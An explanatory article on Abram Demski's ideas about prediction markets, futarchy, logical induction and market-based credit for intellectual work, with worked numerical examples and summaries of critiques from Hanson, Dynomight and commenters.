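# Abram Demski on prediction markets, futarchy and credit for intellectual work

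## Background on prediction markets, futarchy and logical induction

Abram Demski researches the foundations of rational agency, the study of how a reasoner with limited time and memory should form beliefs and make decisions. Demski has written on the discussion site LessWrong about betting markets as institutions that need repair and as a model of reasoning. Five posts develop these ideas: *Futarchy Fix* (2017), *The Bayesian Tyrant* (August 2020), *Time Travel Markets for Intellectual Accounting* (November 2020), *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (February 2025) and, later, *Market Logic I*. The posts are exploratory. Demski likens the work in *Time Travel Markets* to "drawing rough maps with no proper scale". *Market Logic I* was written in a hurry, and Demski warns that its mathematics may need fixing.

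### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on a strike closing a certain port next month is priced at 10 cents, a buyer who puts the chance of closure at 20% expects to collect 20 cents on average. Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain divided by the money put down, so this buyer's expected ROI is 100%. A trader who thinks the chance is only 5% would instead pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the port stays open. That trader values the contract at 95 cents, an expected return of under 6%. Long shots can therefore pay very well, and a union leader able to call the strike could turn 10 cents into a dollar. Demski worries about this kind of incentive in *Futarchy Fix*.

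Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until nobody with money to spare expects to profit by moving it further, so economists read a price of 10 cents as a probability of roughly 10%.

Under the same mechanism, a trader profits only by disagreeing with the current price and being right. If a forecaster rightly gives the closure an 80% chance while the price is 50 cents, each contract brings an expected gain of 30 cents, a return of 60%. If the forecaster arrives a week later, after other traders have come to the same view and bid the price up to 78 cents, the expected gain is 2 cents and the return is under 3%. At 80 cents the expected gain is zero, although the forecast is just as good. In *Time Travel Markets* Demski treats this as a defect in any market meant to measure intellectual contributions, because an explanation can still be valuable after everyone has accepted the facts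 it explains.

### Kelly betting and Bayes' rule

The Kelly criterion is the standard rule for how much a trader should stake on a favourable bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and hence the long-run growth rate of wealth. A bettor who gives probability *q* to an event priced at *p*, with *q* above *p*, stakes the fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of total wealth. Wealth is then multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

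With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, a bettor stakes 0.8 of their wealth and, if right, ends with 0.2 + 0.8/0.5 = 1.8 times what they started with.

A bettor who turns out wrong keeps only the 0.2, which is a harsh penalty for an overconfident estimate. The traders in *The Bayesian Tyrant*, a parable about a kingdom run by betting market, protect themselves by staking a set fraction of the Kelly amount, such as 80%. Staking 80% is equivalent to moving one's estimate a fifth of the way towards the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount.

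Two Kelly bettors, Anna and Ben, each have $50 in a pool. Anna gives the port closure a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.3. Their bets match at a price of 0.6, the average of their estimates weighted by wealth. At that price, Anna stakes $37.50 on closure and Ben stakes $25 against it, which together cover 62.5 contracts of $1. The winner takes the $62.50.

| | Estimate | Wealth before | Wealth if the port closes | Wealth if it stays open |
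|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | $50 | $75 | $12.50 |
| Ben | 0.3 | $50 | $25 | $87.50 |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures if Anna and Ben are treated as two hypotheses, each with a prior weight of one half. The rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then divides by the total. If the port closes, Anna's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and Ben's becomes 0.25. Wealth corresponds to the weight, and the market price corresponds to the total. This match is exact, and it also holds for larger pools and for repeated bets, where the winners' opinions count for more in the next price. A bettor whose estimate equals the price breaks even, just as a hypothesis keeps its weight when its probability equals the weighted average of all the hypotheses' probabilities.

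The calculation doesn't depend on how Anna arrived at 0.9. She might have applied Bayes' rule to a shipping model, copied the odds from another market, or just changed her mind. Wealth moves between bettors according to Bayes' rule whether or not any of them reasons that way, and Demski's argument in *The Bayesian Tyrant* relies on this.

### Futarchy and called-off bets

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use such prices to make decisions. He first posted his proposal for "decision markets" on 25 April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026). The proposal is called futarchy when it is applied to government. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, which officials can check after the fact. Speculators bet on which policies would raise it, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly imply that it would. The case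 for trusting speculators is partly empirical. Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on the forecasts of racing experts, orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts, and internal markets that beat Hewlett Packard's official predictions of its own printer sales. He also concedes some known distortions, such as a bias in the pricing of long shots where trading is costly.

Suppose a parliament has adopted a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100 and must choose between building a railway and widening a motorway. In one market, people trade contracts that pay one cent per index point in ten years, on condition that the government builds the railway. In a second market, they trade the same contracts on condition that it widens the motorway. The railway contract reaches a price of 58 cents and the motorway contract 52 cents, so the government builds the railway. The organisers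 then call off every bet in the motorway market, so buyers get their money back and sellers owe nothing. The railway bets stand. If the index is at 61 ten years later, someone who bought at 58 cents gains 3 cents per contract and the seller loses 3.

Calling off bets lets a trader bet on what the railway would do without also betting on whether the government will build it. But nobody ever finds out whether 52 was a sensible price for the motorway, and traders who drove that price down without good reason lose nothing.

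A separate dispute concerns what the two conditional prices measure. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines the chair of Tesla's board running one market on the share price if the company fires Elon Musk and another on the share price if he stays. The decision itself may reveal information. If traders expect the board to dismiss a chief executive mainly after some disaster that only the board knows about, they will price the "fired" contract lower even if the dismissal would help the company. The price then reflects a correlation between dismissals and bad times rather than the effect of a dismissal, which is what the board wanted to know. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight credits several earlier writers, including Demski in 2017, with essentially the same point. One of Hanson's answers is to use prices conditional on decisions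 made at random. If the board occasionally decided by lottery, and bets paid out only in those cases, a dismissal would carry no information about hidden disasters. This looks sound in principle, but it requires an organisation to make some of its decisions at random, and few boards would agree to that for important choices.

### Logical induction

Demski also uses a market as a model of a single mind, with no human traders. The theory behind this model comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demski also calls the theory Garrabrant induction. It addresses uncertainty about questions that thinking alone could settle. For example, a person who knows how to compute π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. It requires a statement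 to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and if the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The construction begins with a contract for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Each contract is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is that day's price for its contract.

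Payouts depend on what Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process, a slow procedure that outputs theorems one after another. A contract on a sentence is worth $1 once the process has proved the sentence and nothing once it has refuted it. The reasoner's task is to anticipate the process by giving high prices to sentences it will eventually prove and low prices to those it will eventually refute.

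The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader supplies a strategy, which is a function from that day's prices to a list of purchases and sales. For example, a strategy might buy a contract if its price falls below 3 cents, sell it if the price rises above 5 cents, and otherwise do nothing. A trader is the sequence of these strategies, so it can compute for longer and change its approach from one day to the next. The theory considers only traders whose strategies a program can generate in polynomial time, which limits how fast the computation can grow over the days.

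Orders depend on prices, and prices ought to depend on orders. A market-maker resolves this circularity by looking for a fixed point, a set of prices at which the resulting orders cancel out. In *Market Logic I*, which describes a close relative of logical induction, Demski gives an example with one good whose price can never exceed $1. Alice wants to put 70 cents into it, and Bob wants to use 30 cents to bet against it. At a price *p* (in dollars), Alice can buy 0.70/*p* shares, while Bob can sell short 0.30/(1 − *p*), since he must be able to cover the loss if the price climbs to $1. The two quantities are equal at *p* = 0.70, where Alice buys one share and Bob sells one. If the price later drops to 50 cents, Alice has lost 20 cents, Bob has gained 20 cents, and the market-maker breaks even. A theorem guarantees that balancing prices exist as long as the traders' strategies are continuous,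 or nearly so. If a trader's orders jumped abruptly from buying to selling at some price, there might be no balancing price.

The resulting prices are reasonable because they satisfy the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader with a finite tolerance for risk can earn unbounded profits from the market over time. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed near 30 cents for ever-larger *n*. A simple trader could sell every one of these contracts. About a tenth of them would pay out $1, so the trader would make about 20 cents per contract on average, and its winnings would grow without limit as the deductive process worked through the digits. A market that satisfies the criterion cannot leave such an opportunity open indefinitely, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits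 better than chance. They derive many other properties in a similar way, including logical consistency in the limit and a form of trust in the reasoner's own future beliefs.

Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion counts as a logical inductor. The paper proves that at least one can be computed by simulating a market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part with a limited budget. Its inventors call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, it has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long they take to hold.

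### Solomonoff induction, old evidence and radical probabilism

An older ideal of reasoning is Solomonoff induction, from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 papers. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate predictions of the incoming data. Each starts with a weight set by its complexity, which is the length of its shortest description in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as data arrive. A 20-bit hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of a 10-bit one, and catches up after ten observations if it predicted each with certainty while the shorter hypothesis gave each even odds.

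No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, though limiting the programs' running time would give a computable version. A deeper difference from logical induction is in what competes for weight. A Solomonoff hypothesis assigns a probability to every observation, follows the same program throughout, and is treated as if all its consequences had already been computed. A trader in a logical inductor may bet on a single family of sentences, stay out of the rest of the market, and revise its strategy after further computation. Logical inductors lose no predictive power in the limit, where they strictly dominate Solomonoff's predictor.

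Solomonoff induction has an answer to the problem of old evidence, which is difficult for markets. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, and physicists took the explanation as strong support for general relativity. On a strict reading of Bayes' rule, the anomaly could not have supported the theory, because a fact that is already certain has probability 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. A follower of Solomonoff replies that the theory was among the programs from the start, and that people had merely failed to include it in their approximation. The theory should therefore get the weight it would have earned by predicting all the data in order. Demski accepts the critics' rejoinder that adding a hypothesis in this way is not itself a Bayesian update, but he uses the same method in *Time Travel Markets*,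 where a newly submitted model is scored on past events as well as future ones.

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed radical probabilism, would have been less troubled by the rejoinder. LessWrong's page on *Radical Probabilism* describes the view as a form of Bayesianism that rejects the tight link between conditional probability and how beliefs should change. On the classical account, a reasoner becomes certain of an observation and then conditions on it, but Jeffrey held that beliefs can rationally change in other ways. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may move from 30% to 70% confidence that it is green without becoming certain of any proposition that would justify exactly that shift. Prices in a logical inductor can move in the same way when a trader computes for longer and finds a reason to buy, even on a day when the deductive process has output nothing relevant.

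## "Futarchy Fix": bets on events that bettors can cause, and on catastrophe

In *Futarchy Fix*, Demski treats a working futarchy as an agent and asks whether its decisions would serve the people it governs. Enthusiasts were already trying to build futarchies for small and medium-sized groups in 2017, and he wanted to deal with the faults before anyone came to depend on such a system. He thinks a faulty futarchy would be less dangerous than a misaligned superhuman AI, since a futarchy consists of people, who could stop. He also examines the question because a futarchy might be an easier case of AI alignment. It might even bear on AI alignment directly, because some proposed agents that decide by logical induction work much like futarchies.

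Demski finds two failures in prediction markets. Traders can profit by making unlikely events happen, and the market can't put a sensible price on human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

### Rewards for causing rare events

A trader who can bring about an event priced at *p* gets back 1/*p* for every dollar. At 10 cents that is $10, an ROI of 900%, and at 1 cent it is $100. When the event is priced at 10 cents, someone who can prevent it has to buy the other side at 90 cents to gain 10, an ROI of 11%. Demski thinks this is a bad default, because it is easier to commit unpredictable acts of destruction than of creation. The bet pays the same whether the bettor predicted the event or caused it. By spring 2026, some bettors on real markets had already tried something like this, threatening journalists to make them change their coverage, which can decide how a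 bet pays out.

Demski wants bettors to earn the same return on investment from raising an event's probability as from lowering it. He doesn't try to remove all the profit from events that bettors control. He considers three definitions of "the same". Under the first, a tiny increase in the probability should earn as much as an equally tiny decrease. Under the second, forcing the event should earn as much as preventing it, so that a would-be assassin has the same incentive as a would-be bodyguard. Under the third, equal shifts in the logarithm of the odds should earn equal returns, so that doubling the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) earns as much as halving them. The third definition allows for the difficulty of moving a probability that is already near 0 or 1, but Demski didn't work out whether any market could meet it.

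All of this leaves out how hard the event is to cause or prevent. A commenter suggested estimating that difficulty separately, using the Fisher information metric, which measures the distance between probability distributions, as a crude guide.

### Reserves and leverage

Demski uses a reserve, which is extra money that the market locks up with a bet and always returns. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 10 cents, and the market requires a reserve of 50 cents. The buyer puts down 60 cents and receives $1.50 if the event happens or 50 cents if it doesn't. A buyer who gives the event a 20% chance still expects to gain 10 cents, but the expected return on investment falls from 100% to about 17%.

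For an event priced below 0.5, Demski sets the reserve at 1 − 2*p* and sets none on the likelier side. The stake on the unlikely event becomes *p* + (1 − 2*p*) = 1 − *p*. (The post has a minus sign instead of the plus, but reaches the right result.) A bettor who can raise the probability to *p* + *x* expects to receive *p* + *x* + (1 − 2*p*) = 1 − *p* + *x*, a gain of *x* and an ROI of *x*/(1 − *p*). A bettor who can lower the probability by *x* takes the other side. That contract also costs 1 − *p* and is now worth 1 − *p* + *x*, so the ROI is the same. At *p* = 0.1, a shift of five percentage points earns 5.6% in either direction, whereas in an ordinary market it would earn 50% upwards and 5.6% downwards.

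The assassin still has an advantage over the bodyguard, because a probability of 10% has much more room to rise than to fall. Forcing the event earns a 100% return, while preventing it earns 11%. So Demski also cuts the stake on the likelier side. His formula gives a negative reserve there, which he interprets as leverage, with the bettor borrowing 1 − 2*p* and putting down only the remaining *p*. Each side now stakes as much as it can win, so anyone who forces or prevents an event doubles their money, whatever the price.

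| Bet when *p* = 0.1 | Stake | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the event, ordinary market | $0.10 | receives $1.00 | receives nothing | +$0.90 or −$0.10 |
| For the event, with reserve | $0.90 | receives $1.80 | receives $0.80 | +$0.90 or −$0.10 |
| Against the event, ordinary market | $0.90 | receives nothing | receives $1.00 | −$0.90 or +$0.10 |
| Against the event, with leverage | $0.10 | owes $0.80 | receives $0.20 | −$0.90 or +$0.10 |

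The scheme changes how much capital each contract ties up, but the net gain or loss is the same as in an ordinary market. It therefore restrains a saboteur with limited money. A saboteur with $900 can buy 1,000 contracts instead of 9,000, so the profit from forcing the event drops from $8,100 to $900. A saboteur who can afford every contract on offer makes as much as before.

With leverage, the returns are also asymmetric. A bettor who makes the event slightly less likely earns *x*/*p*, while one who makes it slightly more likely earns *x*/(1 − *p*), the reverse of the ordinary market's imbalance. No reserve set by the price alone can satisfy the definition based on odds for shifts of every size. At 10%, doubling the odds adds 8.2 percentage points and halving them removes 4.7, so equal returns would require a stake 1.7 times as large on the event as against it. For a tenfold change in the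 odds, the stake would have to be 4.8 times as large. The market has to set the stake without information about the size of the shift a bettor intends.

Outside lenders could undo the reserve. The bettor is certain to get it back, so a lender can advance that sum for a small fee, and the bettor's own stake falls back to about 10 cents. Demski's partial answer is to finance the leverage out of the reserve, since the two amounts always match (80 cents each at *p* = 0.1). People betting on long shots would then be lending to their opponents and bearing the risk of default, which he expects to make outside lenders more hesitant. But that risk gives outside lenders little reason to hesitate, because their 80 cents is safe whether or not the event happens. The two stakes come to $1 in cash, which covers the 80 cents due to the long-shot bettor if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen and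 the loser defaults, the winner still collects the $1, which is enough to repay the lender, and gains 10 cents instead of 90.

Demski also concedes that his schemes weaken the reward for honest forecasts that differ sharply from the market price. A forecaster who rightly gives a 40% chance to an event priced at 10 cents expects a 300% return in an ordinary market, but 33% with the reserve. Such forecasters would prefer to bet elsewhere, but people betting against long shots would welcome the free leverage, so rival markets wouldn't necessarily attract all the traders.

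Demski also mentions a reserve of ½ − *p*, with which every contract costs 50 cents and a shift of *x* earns 2*x* in either direction. Another option is for a futarchy to raise the ROI on events that its members want and lower it on the opposite events. He finds this more promising but didn't explore it. In a comment, he links to a paper by Peng Shi on prediction mechanisms that don't reward harmful acts. He hadn't read it, but thought it was probably more thorough than his own post.

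### Bets on extinction

The failure to price extinction is an extreme case of a more general distortion. Contracts pay in dollars, and traders care about what those dollars will buy. Suppose an economic collapse has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and would halve the value of money. A dollar won in the collapse is worth half as much as a dollar won otherwise, so the market settles at odds of 1 to 8, a price of about 11 cents. The collapse lowers the market odds by the same factor as the value of money, so anyone reading the price can correct for it without changing how the market trades. If bets on the value of money, conditional on the collapse, show that the dollar would lose half its worth, doubling the odds restores 1 to 4.

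A dollar won is worth nothing if everyone dies, so traders will price a contract that pays out in that event at zero whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Multiplying that price can't recover the right odds, because the result is still zero.

Demski would settle these bets before the disaster. A logical inductor already does something similar, because its deductive process settles bets by proof, without waiting for events. The agent can therefore foresee its own death in some possible world without having to die first. A human market would need a trusted adjudicator able to estimate how many people a plague, an asteroid or a nuclear war would kill, and to rule on conditional bets about such events. Bets on fundamental physics already need a similar arrangement. A contract can't be settled directly by a property of a particle, so it has to pay out based on, say, a peer-reviewed article in a trusted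 journal. In both cases, traders forecast what a slower and more trusted process will conclude.

That also means traders will copy the adjudicator's blind spots. If it underestimates the risk from asteroids, the price will understate that risk too. Demski would let private traders choose their own adjudicators, but for the bets that decide policy, someone has to choose one for everyone. He suggests starting with a minimal system and improving it over time.

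A commenter replied that ordinary markets should already reveal the risk. If everyone knew of a 10% chance of sudden extinction on a certain date, futures contracts on perishable goods for delivery after that date should cost 10% less than contracts for delivery before it. Prices of durable goods should shift by an amount that depends on how fast the goods wear out. But another comment points out that if traders ignored the danger, nobody could make much money by correcting them. They would gain only if the disaster struck, and the gain would be having planned their consumption a little better beforehand. This is a serious objection, since the usual case for trusting prices is that people who spot errors in them get rich. According to the discussion, the behaviour of the Dow Jones index around the Cuban missile crisis isn't encouraging either.

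### Blocking a policy at no cost

Another weakness raised in the comments is that called-off bets let a rich trader block policies for free. In the earlier example, the railway contract stood at 58 cents and the motorway contract at 52. Suppose a wealthy opponent of the railway sells contracts until its price drops to 50 cents. The government then widens the motorway, and the market refunds every bet on the railway. The opponent has lost nothing and can use the same money against the next proposal. Traders who still think the railway contract is worth 58 cents can buy at 50, but they profit only if together they have enough money to push the price back above 52.

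The commenter who raised this calls it "the futarchy exploit" and blames it for a failure in logical inductors known as the five-and-ten problem. An agent must choose between $5 and $10 and uses a logical inductor to predict the result of each choice. One trader bets that taking the $10 will lead to zero utility. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5. The market conditional on taking the $10 never pays out, so the trader keeps its money and can influence the price the same way next time.

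One solution is to try a policy anyway when traders bet aggressively enough against it, so that the pessimists risk losing their money. People would then sometimes have to live under a policy that traders had rightly bet against. The thread leaves open how strong the assumptions must be for this to avoid problems.

Another commenter proposed a market modelled on EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices in which the chooser sees only the result of the option taken. Investors put money behind policies instead of betting on predictions about them, and the market picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to the money behind it. If investors put $60 behind a railway and $40 behind a motorway, the railway goes ahead with probability 60%. Its backers then lose money in proportion to how far the result falls short of the best possible outcome, and that money goes to the motorway's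 backers. If the railway's backers lose $12, the odds for the next choice of this kind become 48 to 52. An opponent of the railway can no longer block it for free, but has to back the motorway and bear the losses if the motorway is chosen and falls short.

The drawback is that investing is risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen, because so much depends on which policy is selected at random. Futarchy's estimates vary less but come with no guarantee. The commenter suggested running both, with the policy market making the decisions and the conditional prices only reducing the variance, and suspected that someone could prove this arrangement optimal.

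Demski again proposed better adjudication. Anyone who claims that a policy would bring disaster would have to submit a plausible model, meaning a fairly short computer program that fits the data so far. An opponent could submit another plausible model in which the disaster doesn't occur, and the models would determine the payouts. A bet on an unbuilt railway could then lose money at least partly because a causal model had counted against it. Demski said he hadn't thought through how this would work, and he didn't intend it to solve the five-and-ten problem, where the agent is uncertain about logic rather than physical causes. Several short programs can also fit the same data but disagree about an untried policy. Three years later, *Time Travel Markets* took up the idea of rewarding short models.

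One idea in a later discussion of logical inductors is to split each trader into two rivals with the same knowledge, whose earnings always sum to zero. This would remove one motive to use false prices to steer the agent. But the prices for actions the agent doesn't take would still come from earlier trading, and nothing would keep them accurate.

### Whether conditional prices show causes

In 2025, Dynomight and Hanson disputed whether conditional prices show causes or only correlations, a problem that arises even when nobody manipulates the market. Dynomight credits a 2017 text by Demski with raising the problem. That text is probably *Futarchy Fix*, but the credit is doubtful. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* lists the post under futarchy's "other issues", apart from earlier writing on correlation and causation, and the body of the post never distinguishes the two. The comments on untested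 policies come closest to doing so.

Dynomight's main example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are called off. Coin A is the better choice, but buyers should bid more for B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. If it turns out to be the heads coin, they will collect $1.

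Dynomight also proves that no change to the payout formula can fix this if the market cancels low-priced bets. Two people who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same payouts, so they bid the same amount.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey ran the coin market on the forecasting site Manifold, and that traders soon pushed coin B to 90%. Bailey revealed B's true nature a day before the close, and the final prices did reflect causes. The newsletter accepts that the example breaks the market, but compares it to gerrymandering, a real danger that careful design can limit. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders chose their moves by conditional market and beat a single opponent 4–3, though it doubts that this is a meaningful test.

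In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased, including in a variant where the bias can last until the decision. He attributes the problem to new information that arrives after the market sets a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision shortly before making it. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the organisers can hold a market before each possible decision and include "wait" among the options.

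A later critique, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can arise even when the market decides everything. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that such a monument would be approved only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the market will approve a statue that makes the country slightly poorer. The belief sustains itself because traders who ignored it would lose money. Field evidence for this is thin. Ford's internal markets, where bets were conditional on the company testing a car feature with customers, overrated weak features, but Ford may also have cancelled some bets that should have paid nothing.

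Hanson's other remedy is to make some decisions at random, but this is harmful when it forces through unwanted changes. In *Decision Selection Bias* he therefore prefers that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. That should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though he admits that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

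According to the bronze-bull critique, if bets also pay out on ordinary decisions, a 5% lottery weakens the misleading correlation by only about 5%. If they pay out only on the lottery decisions, the market refunds nearly everyone, and the exploit from Demski's comment thread returns. Suppose officials decide 1% of cases by coin flip and follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A contractor that props up the price of its own bid risks its money in 0.5% of cases and wins the contract by price in 79%. It could commit about 158 times the value of the contract and still break even on average. An honest trader who trades against it has to tie up similar sums and profits only one time in 200.

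## "Time Travel Markets": credit for explanations that come after the facts

*Time Travel Markets* grew out of a discussion about how to judge intellectuals. In a 2020 LessWrong post, *Can we hold intellectuals to similar public standards as athletes?*, Ozzie Gooen compares judging the basketball player LeBron James with judging the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. People can judge James from tables of statistics, and can switch to another measure if one seems unreliable. To decide how far to trust Haidt, they have to check a sample of his claims, learn enough psychology to follow his critics, count citations, read the "Reception" part of his Wikipedia page, ask friends, or go by gut feeling. Gooen thinks judging intellectuals matters far more, because a bad choice of whom to trust can leave a reader with a systematically biased view of the world.

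Demski commented that prediction markets with their own virtual currency were an obvious candidate for the job, but he thought one of the largest problems was that a forecasting record undervalues people who contribute to the thought process. Another commenter agreed and described forecasters as only one layer of intellectual life. A theorist may build a detailed model of the economy but publish few forecasts, while the people who use the model to make forecasts earn the track record. The public then learns to trust the forecasters Alice, Bob and Carol without learning that all three rely on George's theory of wages.

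A market also pays nothing for explaining what traders already believe. A trader who worked out general relativity in 1915 couldn't have profited from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because it was already known.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) treats much the same feature as a virtue. He argues that if nearly everyone already accepts a conclusion, even without seeing the new evidence for it, whoever announces it should get little credit for an "obvious" claim. Academics should also lose credit when they are wrong, because otherwise they could gain by backing every claim. Bets meet both conditions. Demski is concerned with the case where everyone agrees on the facts and only the explanation is new. He doesn't dispute that surprising claims should earn credit.

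### How a model trades in the past

Demski first turns an argument into a model, a formally described way of making predictions. The market can then run the model on data from before anyone thought of the argument.

When someone submits a model, the market gives it a starting sum that halves with every bit of complexity, as a hypothesis's weight does in Solomonoff induction. A 10-bit model starts with 1/1,024 of a unit. The market then replays its history, and the model bets on each past question at the price that stood at the time, winning or losing according to what happened. By the end, its account holds what it would have held if it had traded from the beginning. Human traders' bets count only from the moment they make them, which gives people a reason to submit a model instead of just betting on its conclusions.

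The old prices and everyone else's accounts stay fixed during the replay. Demski doesn't want to recalculate the whole market with an extra trader in it, because that would take winnings away from people whose forecasts were good at the time. He acknowledged that fixed prices might cause problems but couldn't think of any when he wrote the post.

The model keeps its account and continues to bet. Its creator can't withdraw the money, so the model can gain credibility from new evidence even if the creator loses faith in it. The creator receives a second sum as a reward, also set by the model's complexity, which the market replays in the same way. Once the replay reaches the present, the creator can do anything with that money. The creator loses no money if the model performs badly. Demski saw little point in a penalty, since people can test a model privately and keep it to themselves if it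 loses.

Demski uses this to answer a philosophical question that radical probabilists have to address, which is when a prediction must be made in advance to earn credit. His rule is that predictions made after the fact earn credit to the extent that simple models generate them.

### A currency that nobody can buy

The market has to create both of these sums from nothing, which it couldn't do with dollars. Demski also wants a currency that records accuracy and that people can't transfer. A commenter doubted that this is possible, because people could use side bets to buy reputation with dollars. A buyer who wants 10 units could bet dollars that their own account will stay below 10 until a certain day. Someone who holds units could take the other side, make deliberately bad trades with that account until it reached 10, and collect the dollars.

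New users need some currency too. If they all received the same amount, a crowd of newcomers with no track record could control prices, and anyone with a bad record would benefit from opening a new account. Demski considers giving the *n*th account *c*ⁿ units, with *c* below 1, so that the total can never pass *c*/(1 − *c*). Halving the budget each time (*c* = 0.5) seems too harsh to him. The alternative is to give the *n*th account 1/*n* units. The total then grows without limit, but only by about one unit each time the number of users multiplies by 2.7. He justifies this growth by saying that a larger market can absorb more newcomers with bad opinions.

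| Budget of the *n*th account | Total after 1,000 users | Budget of the 1,000th user | First user's share of all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ⁿ | 1.0 | practically nothing | 50% |
| 0.99ⁿ | 99 | 0.00004 | 1% |
| 0.999ⁿ | 632 | 0.37 | 0.2% |
| 1/*n* | 7.5 | 0.001 | 13% |

If one person then opened 1,000 fake accounts, they would receive 27% of all starting budgets with *c* = 0.999, about 8% under the 1/*n* rule and almost nothing with *c* = 0.99. The rules that best limit this kind of abuse also give honest latecomers smaller budgets. Demski leaves *c* open because the choice depends on how much the designers value fairness to new users.

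### How much a model can earn

Suppose a 10-bit model gave a probability of 0.9 to each of 20 outcomes, all of which happened. The model starts with 1/1,024 units and bets by the Kelly rule. If the market price was 0.8 each time, every outcome multiplies its account by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the account grows about 10.5-fold, to 0.010 units. If the price was 0.5, every outcome multiplies the account by 1.8, and the model ends with about 124 units. The model's creator receives an equal amount.

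Under the 1/*n* rule, 1,000 users start with a total of 7.5 units. The model and its creator would now hold about 249 units, or 97% of the currency.

This happens because prices are fixed in the replay. In a live market, the model's purchases would have pushed the price up as its account grew. Against opponents who held one unit in total and stuck to an estimate of 0.5, it would have finished with 0.99 units, nearly everything they had. In the replay, the price stays at 0.5 however rich the model becomes, and its winnings don't come out of anyone else's account. When the market price was 0.8, the model's account stays small, and the replay gives almost the same result as live trading.

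Demski wrote that the supply of model money is finite because the prior probabilities of all models sum to 1. That is true of the starting sums, but the winnings have a different limit. A Kelly bettor's final account is its starting sum multiplied by its probability for the whole record and divided by the market's probability for that record. The creators' total winnings across all possible models therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the market's probability for the record. This limit is 87 units for 20 outcomes priced at 0.8 each, and more than a million for 20 outcomes priced at 0.5. It is finite for any given record, but it rises with every outcome that the market priced below 1.

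Few useful models fit into 10 bits, which is barely more than one typed character. A model of 1,000 bits, about as long as a 125-character line of text, starts with almost nothing. If each outcome multiplies its account by 1.8, it needs roughly 1,180 outcomes to reach a single unit. The next 12 outcomes multiply the account by more than 1,000. So a realistic model would earn a negligible sum for a long time and then an absurdly large one, and neither would measure its author's contribution well.

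### Copies, guesses and stored history

A commenter found three ways to exploit the scheme. The first is to repeatedly resubmit a profitable model with trivial changes. Each replay uses the original prices, so every copy can profit from the same past mistakes. Eight variants, each three bits longer than the original, would together earn as much as the original did.

Demski agreed that this is a problem, but thought it would matter less "in the limit of competitive play". Whoever discovers a theory will submit the variants before anyone else can, so the money will still go to the right person. He added that the payments have some Bayesian justification, since a theory with many formulations deserves more prior weight than its most elegant formulation has alone. This may settle who gets paid, but it leaves open how much they should get, and it would reward discoverers for spending time rewording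 their theories.

The second trick is to submit models at random until some do well, and the third is to submit a model that just stores the history. Demski expected the complexity penalty to handle stored history. A list of 20 yes-or-no outcomes takes 20 bits, so the model starts with about a millionth of a unit. If the market gave each actual outcome a probability of 0.5, the model doubles its money 20 times and ends with 1. If the market gave each one 0.8, the model ends with only 0.00008. The model also needs some bits to indicate that a literal record follows, and if that takes 10 bits, the two results shrink to 0.001 and less than a ten-millionth.

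Demski found the argument weaker than he had hoped once he had written it out, and he called the problem serious. One unit is what the first user receives under the 1/*n* rule, and 1,000 times what the thousandth receives. Even the version with 10 extra bits earns about as much as the thousandth user receives. Random guessing can do equally well, because wrong guesses aren't penalized. Someone could submit every possible record of 20 coin tosses as a separate 20-bit model, and the correct one would earn the same unit.

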